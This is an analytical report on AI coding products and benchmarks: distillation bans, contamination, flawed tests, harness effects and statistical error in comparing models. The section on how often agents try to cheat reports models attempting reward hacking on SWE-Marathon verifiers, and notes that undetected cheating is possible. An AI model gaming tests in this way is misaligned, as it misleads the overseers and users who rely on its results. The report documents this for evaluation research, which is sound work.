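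### Training on a competitor's outputs

Model suppliers forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out using Claude "to train competing AI models". OpenAI's business terms contain a similar ban, and OpenAI points out that xAI's do too. The bans mainly target distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another model's output.

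The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, as in DeNovoSWE and RepoFactory. The student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and training reduces

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln q(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the teacher's t-th token, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and q(yₜ) is the probability the student assigned to that token given everything before it. A token the student assigned 50 percent adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it assigned 90 percent adds 0.11. A developer that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to the tokens it didn't choose, which contain more information, but an outside customer usually gets only the text.

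Suppliers can make copying harder by hiding some of that text. OpenAI, for example, has shown summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text since 2024, and gave competition as one reason. But a supplier can't hide the tool calls, because the harness has to carry them out. Those calls are most of what a student model needs to imitate an agent.

The student may not need many sessions. The older DeNovoSWE student came within ten points of its teacher on one benchmark after training on about 11,000 sessions, and a popular product could collect that many very quickly. Imitation alone rarely makes a student better than its teacher, but it gives the student a much better starting point for reinforcement learning.

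xAI did copy from OpenAI to some extent. OpenAI supports its claim about Musk's testimony with a link to a Forbes article of 30 April 2026, which reported an admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI data. The testimony concerned xAI before it owned a coding product, so it gives OpenAI grounds for caution about Cursor without showing that anyone misused Cursor's data.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Cursor built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. If the accusation is right, some of Claude's abilities could have reached Composer without any copying by Cursor, and Anthropic's contract with Cursor would have done little to prevent this.

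Even an honest company would find the boundary hard to draw. Suppose an OpenAI model writes the new billing code for Task B in Grok Build, and the programmer changes two lines and commits the result. The account's settings permit training. The file is now the customer's code, but the model wrote most of it. Training on the programmer's two lines seems harmless, but training on the whole file would teach Grok to write what OpenAI's model wrote. A filter could exclude every line that came from a competitor's model, but it would have to track those lines through later edits, and removing them would also remove much of the context that made the programmer's correction useful.

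Suppliers have a reasonable case for the bans. Training a leading model is expensive, and a competitor that can copy its behaviour through an ordinary account avoids much of that cost. A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Critics answer that the same suppliers trained on public writing and code without asking the people who wrote it. The word "competing" is also very broad, since almost any model a customer trains could compete with a general-purpose model. Cursor kept its access while it trained Composer, which suggests that suppliers enforce the bans at their discretion, leaving independent products dependent on their goodwill.

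### Google's coding team

Google has its own models, chips, data centres and coding products, so no supplier could cut it off, but it still fell behind in coding. In April 2026, The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a team to improve Gemini's performance on long programming tasks, such as writing new software from scratch. The details that follow come from that report's unnamed sources and a leaked memo, as summarised in The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*.

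Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run Gemini's pre-training, led the team. Part of the motivation was a belief among Google's own researchers that Anthropic's coding tools were better. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was directly involved and wrote in the memo that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". He also saw coding as a step towards AI that could do much of AI researchers' work. The memo may exaggerate the gap because it was meant to rouse employees, but Brin had little reason to invent it.

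Brin required every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex tasks. Google also ranked teams by how much they used Jetski, its internal coding tool. An engineer can climb such a ranking by giving the agent pointless work. Still, the policy would produce a steady supply of sessions in which skilled programmers work on difficult tasks, which is the kind of data DeepSeek and Xiaomi train on. It isn't clear from the leaks whether Google trained on these sessions.

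Google relied increasingly on models trained on its internal code, which looks very different from most public code. It can't release these models, but they can speed up its engineers' work and help build the models it does release. Customers therefore benefit indirectly, and perhaps only slightly if what the models learn from Google's code doesn't carry over to a booking service like the one in Task B.

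Four months after the report, TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) still described Google as trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has since released the Gemini 4 models, which do well in Arena's votes on web pages, but those votes are weak evidence of performance on the long tasks the team was set up to improve.

### Products, priorities or computing power

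The order of events suggests that weak coding products weren't the original reason Google and SpaceX's AI unit fell behind, although a popular product does supply data and revenue. Programmers were already choosing Claude models in Cursor in 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code. Google had Jules and Antigravity by the end of 2025 and still needed a special team the following April. The choice of harness usually changes a capable model's benchmark score by only a few points, so a poor harness is also unlikely to explain a large gap in ability. A product may matter more for keeping a lead than for gaining one, since Claude Code's revenue helps pay for the next model.

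A shortage of computing power explains Cursor's difficulties well, as Cursor itself said, but it doesn't explain Grok's. SpaceX rented a large part of its capacity to Anthropic while Grok lagged behind Claude, and a company held back mainly by a shortage of chips would have kept that capacity. Everybody was rationing computing power to some degree that spring. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic was metering use at peak hours and that OpenAI had dropped Sora, its video generator, partly to free up computing power. Anthropic still led in coding despite its shortage, so how a company used its chips must have mattered as well as how many it had.

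Training priorities are the best explanation for Google's lag. Google had the chips and thousands of programmers, and it responded by setting up a dedicated team and ordering its engineers to use agents. OpenAI made a similar choice when it gave up Sora. The evidence about Google is weaker than the evidence about Cursor because it depends on leaks and on what executives thought was wrong.

At SpaceX's AI unit, a shortage of people was probably just as important. Its research leaders had left, and before signing the merger agreement, SpaceX arranged for certain Cursor employees to "revest" their shares, which usually means they must stay to keep their full payout. Google had also paid mainly for people when it hired Windsurf's leaders. If experienced researchers were the scarce resource in both cases, a competitor without a large coding product could catch up by hiring them, for far less than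 $60 billion.

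## Benchmarks for long coding tasks

Benchmarks give every model the same jobs and check the results with software. This makes them more direct evidence of how well a developer's model would handle Task B than leaked memos, takeover prices or revenue figures, which are weak indicators. Most benchmarks of work on existing code follow a pattern set by SWE-bench.

### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

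SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned 2,294 resolved issue reports from 12 Python projects into coding tasks. One of the reports was about Django, a framework for building websites, which queried its database during a login even if there was no username to look up. A programmer fixed this by adding two lines that end the login attempt early if the username or password is missing.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading, which works as in the training task about late reminder e-mails. The agent starts from the unfixed code, and its solution has to pass all the hidden tests, both those that failed before the fix and those that already passed. For the Django bug, a previously failing test might check that a login without a username causes no query, and a previously passing test might check that ordinary logins still work.

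Grading code by running tests that programmers wrote is easy and repeatable. However, the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular solution, so a different solution can fail them even if it is just as good. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than a project's maintainers would apply before merging the code.

OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems to remove faulty tasks. It released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

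### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped separating the leaders

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had solved 95.0 percent of the set and Claude Mythos Preview 93.9 percent, according to Digital Applied (2026). That difference of 1.1 points is five or six tasks. Chance alone gives a score near 95 percent on 500 tasks a margin of error of about two points either way.

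OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores in February, when the best score was still 80.9 percent. It had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One task, from the code checker Pylint, was to show more information in diagrams. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features beyond those in the description. For example, a fix to the mathematics library SymPy addressed three separate reports, but the task description included only one, so agents that fixed only that problem failed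 the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included benchmark tasks or their solutions. It used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some original fixes or task descriptions in detail. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers.

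The later scores strengthen the case for contamination. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If all of these had been impossible, no model could have scored above 84 percent. A model that scores 95 percent has failed only 25 tasks, so it must have solved at least 57 of the faulty ones. Models may have solved some of these by guessing from a project's naming habits, and the audit may have been too strict about others, but memory probably explains many of the successes. On one such task, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning a setting introduced in a later version of Django, which the hidden tests required.

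### Five successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Other researchers have built benchmarks with longer tasks, larger codebases or both.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting point | Typical length | Grading | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865, of which 731 are public | Existing code | Average fix of 107 lines in four files | Hidden tests | 80.3%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
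| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Little or no code | 3.4 hours for an expert | Tests of the finished work | 91.4%, Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 |
| LongCLI-Bench | 20 | Some empty folders, some existing code | Over 16 hours for an expert | Two sets of tests, plus a score for partial progress | 16.7%, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| LoLBench | 100 | Existing systems averaging 2.4 million lines | Average change of 5,500 lines in 65 files | Hidden tests of the whole system | 14%, Claude Opus 5, September 2026 |
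| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Mixed, mostly new programs | 40 to 400 hours for an expert | Hidden tests, speed limits, comparison with existing programs | Under 30%, June 2026 |

The three low scores predate Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so they are not evidence of what the best models could do in December.

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, leaves out trivial fixes. People also rewrote the task descriptions, adding requirements and, where necessary, the function names that the tests expect. These additions prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`, but they make the tasks less like Task B, where nobody supplies such details.

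Deng and colleagues also bought private code from 18 start-ups and made 276 of the tasks from it. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8 percent of the public tasks but only 15.7 percent of the private ones. Contamination of the public set and messier commercial code could each explain part of the gap, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as configuring a server or repairing a database query. Its tasks average less than one file of starting code, so it is weak evidence about large codebases. The leading models' scores on version 2.1 are also too close together to compare them well. The Terminal-Bench team reports that Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on that version but 12.7 points apart on version 3.0, which has 74 harder tasks.

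Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench followed in August 2026. The team removed eight tasks, including two that the newest models always solved and two whose solutions had become public, and fixed 19 others. It now changes the main version number whenever an update makes old results incomparable. In late November, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 65.8 percent on version 4.1, behind Copilot Fusion at 71.2 percent, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Models of similar strength could score 91 percent or 66 percent depending on the version, so a Terminal-Bench score is ambiguous without its version number.

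The top score on LongCLI-Bench is 16.7 percent, partly because its tasks were chosen to be hard for agents. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 958 computer science assignments and 50 jobs based on real work. They had an earlier agent, Codex, attempt the assignments and discarded those it handled easily. They noted that Codex did well on most of the coursework.

Their scores for partial progress are more informative. Agents usually failed early, with most tasks stalling before they were 30 percent complete. On average, agents kept over 98 percent of existing features working, but in 12 to 30 percent of attempts they broke at least one. A company with paying users would care more about how often agents break a feature.

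### LoLBench: from a proposal to a change in a large system

Large open-source projects often discuss a major change in writing before anyone programs it. For example, Python's developers published a proposal to replace the language's parser. The proposal described the design, but somebody still had to work out how to fit the new parser into the existing code.

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks made from proposals of this kind, covering 29 systems such as Python, Kubernetes and Kafka. Each system has at least 50,000 lines of code, and for each task the original programmers changed at least 1,000 lines in ten or more files. Each proposal must correspond to exactly one merged pull request and be older than the change, which rules out descriptions written from the finished code.

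The agent gets the proposal, which averages about 5,000 words, and the system as it was before the change. It works offline for up to six hours. The hidden tests use the system from outside, as a customer or another program would, so the agent can organise its code differently from the original programmers.

A project's own tests may cover only part of a proposal, so the researchers also checked the tests. They made deliberately faulty versions of the correct solution, for instance by removing a feature or changing a required limit. If a faulty version passed the tests, they added one that it failed. In Task B, the tests would have to catch a version that converts single appointments correctly but moves weekly meetings when the clocks change.

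The team tested 28 combinations of six models and five harnesses. Claude Opus 5 did best, solving 14 tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, while half the combinations solved two or fewer. In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 52.7 percent of the tests for new behaviour and finished 26.3 percent of the sections that the proposals required. It had therefore built much of the required work in many of the tasks it failed.

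The researchers then gave three agents extra help taken from the correct solution: a list of its files and a specification of its functions.

| Agent | Solved from the proposal alone | Solved with the extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 34% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 17% |

Much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding what to change, which is also a large part of Task B. In nearly all the combinations, agents changed on average only 37 to 65 percent of the existing files that the human programmers had changed. Agents may have left some of the other files unchanged because they chose a different but valid design. The extra help may also have given agents names that the tests required but the proposals did not specify, which would make the gain look larger than it was. Even with that help, Opus 5 failed two-thirds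 of the tasks.

LoLBench's code is public, so contamination is possible here too, but any contamination would have raised the scores, and they are still low. The tasks are also more favourable to the agent than Task B, because they come with a design of about 5,000 words, which a customer asking for time-zone support wouldn't write.

### SWE-Marathon: days of work in one attempt

SWE-Marathon has much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert would need between 40 and 400 hours for each task, while agents get two to ten hours. One task is to write a C compiler, which turns C code into a program a computer can run. The verifier compares the new compiler's results with those of an established compiler in 896 tests. Another task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers, in a different programming language.

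Other tasks require a working copy of a well-known product, such as the office chat program Slack. For four of these, an AI agent also operates the finished application through a browser. The attempt gets the lower of its test and browser scores, so a product that passes every test still fails if its interface is unusable.

The team tested 13 combinations of model and harness, and each made five attempts at every task, for a total of 100 attempts per combination. None scored as high as 30 percent. If the attempts were independent, a score near 30 percent would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one combination is better than another.

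An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, nearly seven times the length of Task B's codebase. The median was only 7.6 million, but a few very large attempts raised the average, the largest using 877 million. Nearly all the tokens were history that the harness resent at every step, and the models wrote only about 0.5 percent of the total.

Attempts that used more tokens didn't succeed more often. Among attempts at the same task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for the fifth that used the most. Some agents repeated themselves, and one made 877 identical tool calls in a row. Claude Code passed 41.9 percent of the time in runs with the least repetition and 3.2 percent in those with the most. Repetition may be as much a sign that an agent is stuck as a cause of failure.

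Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures on ten of the tasks. Code that didn't work accounted for 42 percent, and running out of time for 31 percent. All but two of the failures showed signs that the agent had checked its work poorly. Better testing before submission might have revealed the fault, as the full test run did for billing in Task B, though it wouldn't always have led to a fix.

### Building whole products from empty folders

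Desai and colleagues left the product copies out of their analysis of failures. In August 2026, Mercor, a company that evaluates AI models, published an extension devoted to such products, *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026). Eight models tried to build 12 business applications from detailed specifications, starting from empty folders. All the models used the same harness and made three attempts at each product.

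Half the score came from tests of the application's API, and half from an AI agent that tried to use the application in a browser.

| Model | Average share passed | Programming-interface tests | Browser checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 78% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42% | 43% | 41% |
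| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 39% | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27% | 33% | 20% |

These figures are shares of individual checks passed, so they aren't comparable with SWE-Marathon's share of fully solved tasks. An application can pass 74 percent of its checks and still be unfit to sell.

The two kinds of check often gave different results. GPT-5.5's versions of HubSpot, a program for managing customer contacts, passed about 85 percent of the interface tests but only 14 percent of the browser checks. The functions existed, but users couldn't reach them from the screen. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions had the opposite fault in some cases, with screens that reported success when nothing had changed in the underlying system. A voter on a site such as Arena would notice the unreachable functions but probably not the false reports of success.

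The copies of Calendly, an appointment-booking service, are similar in subject to Task B. The eight models produced 24 versions, of which 18 offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward and 16 let two people book the same slot. Models passed 84 percent of the tests in Calendly's easiest group and 33 percent of its scheduling tests.

Mercor's charts overstate that kind of contrast a little because they compare the group of tests that models handled best with the group they handled worst, and those would differ somewhat even if all the groups were equally hard. But the averages by type of test show the same pattern, with 79 percent for logging in and 43 percent for time-related logic.

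Chauhan and colleagues argue that existing code makes work easier because an agent inherits decisions about matters such as time zones. This is true of many repositories, but in Task B the inherited decision is the problem. The agent has to find every place that depends on it and keep the old appointments intact. A task that starts from an empty folder doesn't test either ability.

### Contamination and the CursorBench case

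Researchers have tried several ways to prevent contamination. Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licences require anyone distributing modified versions to share the code, hoping that AI companies would avoid training on them. Feng and colleagues changed the names and background stories in their coursework. Both methods may fail, since a company may train on the code anyway and a model may recognise a disguised exercise. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro as well, though it was rarer and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

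Private code is a stronger protection. Real-SWE, for example, consists of ten tasks from codebases that its makers licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 led it with 38.8 percent in September 2026, according to Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). Outsiders can't inspect the tasks because the code is private, and ten tasks are too few to represent software work in general.

CursorBench was also private, but an old copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data. Cursor disclosed this when it and SpaceXAI released the model. It said the model had an advantage on CursorBench as a result, and left those scores out of the announcement. It also removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark.

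Such an accident can help a model even if it has seen none of the answers. If Task B's codebase had been in the training data, the agent might already know that billing gets its times from `begins()` and could skip a search that another model has to make. If that copy of the codebase was newer than some of the tasks, it would also have contained their solutions.

Cursor said that the size of the advantage was unclear. One way to estimate it is to compare Grok 4.5's lead over other models on older tasks with its lead on tasks written after the copy was made. If the lead is smaller on the newer tasks, the difference would suggest how much the leaked code helped.

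Keeping a benchmark secret protects it from other developers, but not from mistakes by an owner who also trains models. Cursor deserves credit for disclosing the accident. Because the benchmark is secret, no outsider could have done so, and outsiders can't tell how often such accidents go unnoticed.

### Tests that reject good work or accept bad work

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for only a few months. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that top scores on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

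An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Some tests required details that the description omitted, and some descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the instructions required a single space but the hidden test required two.

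Other tests were too weak and let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. Strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, but the two errors don't cancel out in comparisons between models, because strict tests favor a model that happens to share the original programmers' habits and weak tests favor a careless one.

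OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and didn't name a replacement. It had a commercial interest in doing so, because the 80.3 percent score belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But an independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, also supports its conclusion. The audit judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable as written, which is lower than OpenAI's estimate but covers a narrower kind of fault.

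Repairing a benchmark's faulty tasks can change which system appears better. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). One task required code for one type of database while its tests expected another. In others, outside software had changed, or the time and memory limits were too tight for valid solutions. On version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 percent in Claude Code and 62.9 percent in Terminus 2, an open-source harness. After the repairs, it scored 70.1 percent in Claude Code and 63.8 percent in Terminus 2.

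### Harnesses and budgets

Changing the harness usually moves a capable model's score by only a few points, but the gaps between leading models are often just as small. GPT-5.5 has at least four published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI reported 88.0 percent, while Anthropic got about 81 percent with mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World (2026). Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard lists it at 83.2 percent with Codex and 78.0 percent with Terminus 2.

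The top-ranked model depends on who ran the test. Snorkel AI's archived list has GPT-6 Astra first, with 87.4 percent in Codex. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) uses Terminus 2 for the models it lists at the top, and has Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.6 percent, less than half a point ahead of Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* has Claude Fable 5.1 first with 91.4 percent. The lists also cover different models, so their rankings conflict less than they appear to.

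Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* points out that the benchmark had three "best" scores in June 2026. Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent in Anthropic's own harness, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1 percent in Scale AI's standard set-up, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.1 percent on the private start-up code. The models, harnesses and tasks all differ, so the 33-point range doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

Limits on time, steps and money can matter as much as tools. Deng and colleagues stopped each agent after 50 turns in their 2025 tests. On LoLBench, Opus 5 needed an average of 166 turns in Claude Code, so a 50-turn limit would have ended many attempts well before the agent finished. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the leading models now rarely run out of time. Agents are told their time limit on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which lets them plan, but not on SWE-Marathon.

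Developers often leave out details of the harness, prompts and settings when they announce a model. In September 2026, Marie wrote in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that someone relying only on the published figures might conclude that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had beaten GPT-6 at agentic coding, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie considered the reality more complicated because the announcements gave little information about these details.

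One fair way to compare models is to test them all with the same harness and limits. Another is to test each developer's complete product, since developers train models for their own harnesses and customers use them there. The first method compares models and the second compares products, so a table that mixes their results is not a fair comparison of either.

### How often agents try to cheat

Long runs give agents more time to look for shortcuts. Desai and colleagues used a language model to check all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs for reward hacking. They found attempts in 13.8 percent of the runs. In 132 runs (10.2 percent), the agent submitted work that contained a clear attempt to get around the verifier, and none of these submissions earned any reward.

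GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26.0 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and none for MiniMax M2.7. If the verifiers had accepted all of it, GPT-5.5's pass rate would have been 26 percentage points higher and Opus 4.7's only half a point higher. A benchmark with weaker defences could therefore rank the models by how often they cheat.

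Many benchmarks lack defences against cheating by agents. Desai and colleagues cite a study that found over 15 percent of the tasks in five major terminal benchmarks had verifiers that an agent could cheat. To prevent such cheating, SWE-Marathon's team had an agent search each task for exploits before accepting it, and Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs its verifier in a separate container from the agent.

Of GPT-5.5's 42 classified failures in Terminus 2, 24 involved reward hacking. The benchmark correctly counts these as failures, but blocking a cheat doesn't show whether the model had the ability to do the work honestly.

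Desai and colleagues treat their cheating rates as minimums because the audit can detect only cheating that leaves traces. An agent that quietly adjusted its program to suit the visible tests might leave none. The finding that no cheat succeeded has the same limit, because an exploit that passed both the verifier and the audit would have counted as an honest success.

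## From benchmark scores to a gap between developers

Two models can tie on one benchmark and differ by almost 19 points on another. *From Repositories to Training Environments*, the November 2026 paper on RepoFactory, compares its own small model with much larger ones. Six rows from that comparison follow.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | NL2Repo-Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
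| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% | 75.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 64.6% | 56.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6% | 67.7% | 55.9% | 86.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.8% | 62.1% | 48.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 58.6% | 45.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 33.4% | 70.3% |

All six models predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 5 by 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but trails it by 14.6 on SWE-bench Pro and 18.5 on NL2Repo-Bench. It also leads Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max by 10.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 3.1 on SWE-bench Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes last on every benchmark, trailing Opus 5 by 15 to 42 points. Part of that gap is due to its age, since Google released it in February 2026.

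SWE-bench Verified can't distinguish Opus 5 from Sol because each fails only about 20 of the 500 tasks. Near the top of the scale, the same gap in points also means a larger relative difference in failure rates. Qwen3.8-Max is 10 to 12 points behind Opus 5 on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but it fails 3.6 times as often as Opus 5 on Verified and only 1.6 times as often on Pro.

The largest gaps are on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests long tasks that don't start from existing code. The agent gets a requirements document and an empty workspace, and has to produce a complete, installable project. The score is the average share of tests passed, so Opus 5's 75.3 percent doesn't mean it finished three-quarters of the projects. When *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) came out in December 2025, the best agents averaged below 40 percent and rarely reproduced a whole project.

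SWE-bench Pro starts from existing code, as Task B does, but its fixes are much shorter. LoLBench is closer to Task B because it requires large changes to existing systems. With each model running in its own developer's harness, Opus 5 solved 14 percent of LoLBench tasks and Sol solved 3 percent. That gap is smaller in percentage points than the one on SWE-bench Pro, but Opus 5 solved nearly five times as many tasks as Sol.

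Training can also raise a model's score on one benchmark without raising its scores on others. After training on tasks similar to those in NL2Repo-Bench, the paper's own small model narrowly passed GPT-5.5 on that benchmark, but it was still 11 points behind on SWE-bench Pro and 33 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

### Where the numbers came from

RepoFactory tested its own models in Claude Code but gives no source or harness for the closed models' scores, so the harnesses may have differed. It lists GPT-5.5 at 73.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below the four other published scores for that model, which range from 78 to 88 percent. Opus 5 and Sol tie on that benchmark, but the true gap between them could easily be a few points in either direction.

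Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on SWE-bench Multilingual also looks odd. The paper reports 44.0 percent, 37 points below the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. None of the other large models drops by more than nine points between the two. A faulty set-up seems a more likely cause than a weakness so specific to Gemini.

The paper's averages are a worse guide than its individual scores because they are calculated over different sets of benchmarks for different models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 averages 70.7 percent and GLM-5.2 averages 69.9. But Kimi K2.6 has no score on NL2Repo-Bench, the hardest of the five benchmarks for most models. Without that benchmark, GLM-5.2 would average 75.1.

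### How much of a gap could be chance

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work its makers could have chosen. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 30 percent on 20 tasks has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/20) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points. A score of 96 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of 0.9 points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the interval for the first score runs from about 10 to 50 percent.

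The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The next table applies this formula to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that their SWE-bench Pro scores cover the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Opus 5's lead over Sol | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | −0.2 points | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
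| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 18.5 | at most 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| LoLBench | 100 | 11.0 | 3.9 |

Chance is unlikely to explain Opus 5's lead on SWE-bench Pro, NL2Repo-Bench and LoLBench, but it could easily explain Qwen3.8-Max's 3.1-point lead over Sol on SWE-bench Pro, which is only 1.3 standard errors.

These errors are probably a little too large, because both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Correcting for this doesn't help much when there are very few tasks. Suppose one model solves 6 of 20 tasks (30 percent) and another solves the same 6 plus 3 more (45 percent). If two equally good models differed on three tasks, the same model would solve all three one time in four.

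The formula also leaves out any error that adding more tasks wouldn't reduce. For example, if OpenAI is right that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, part of Opus 5's lead on that benchmark may come from guessing unstated details better.

### One harness, and the gap still moves

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, ran a better-controlled comparison in April 2026. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and several American models in the same simple harness, with the same token limits. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, 81 percent to 74. On PortBench, CAISI's private coding benchmark, the gap was 34 points, 78 percent to 44.

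In PortBench, the agent receives a working command-line tool and has to rewrite it in another programming language, so it has existing code to read but writes a new program. Every model had the same harness and limits, so those can't explain why the gap was five times as large on PortBench. Contamination may account for some of the difference, because SWE-bench Verified is public and PortBench isn't.

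Two American developers also change places between these tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 87.1 to 81.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-5.5 leads by 78.0 to 60.7 on PortBench. Both differences are more than two and a half standard errors.

CAISI's scores for Chinese models are lower than those in the RepoFactory paper. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's tests, 5.7 points behind GPT-5.5, but is 0.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in the paper. CAISI attributes its generally lower scores to differences in prompts, harness and token limits. A reader might also suspect a US agency of choosing tests that favor US companies. CAISI committed to its benchmarks for the DeepSeek evaluation before it had the results, which partly addresses that concern, but outsiders can't inspect PortBench.

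### Time horizons

METR measures agents by time horizon instead of by percentage score. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The agent usually works several times faster than the human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, times them on most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours (√(2 × 8)). Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

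As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. One way to write that curve is

success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting success to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β)

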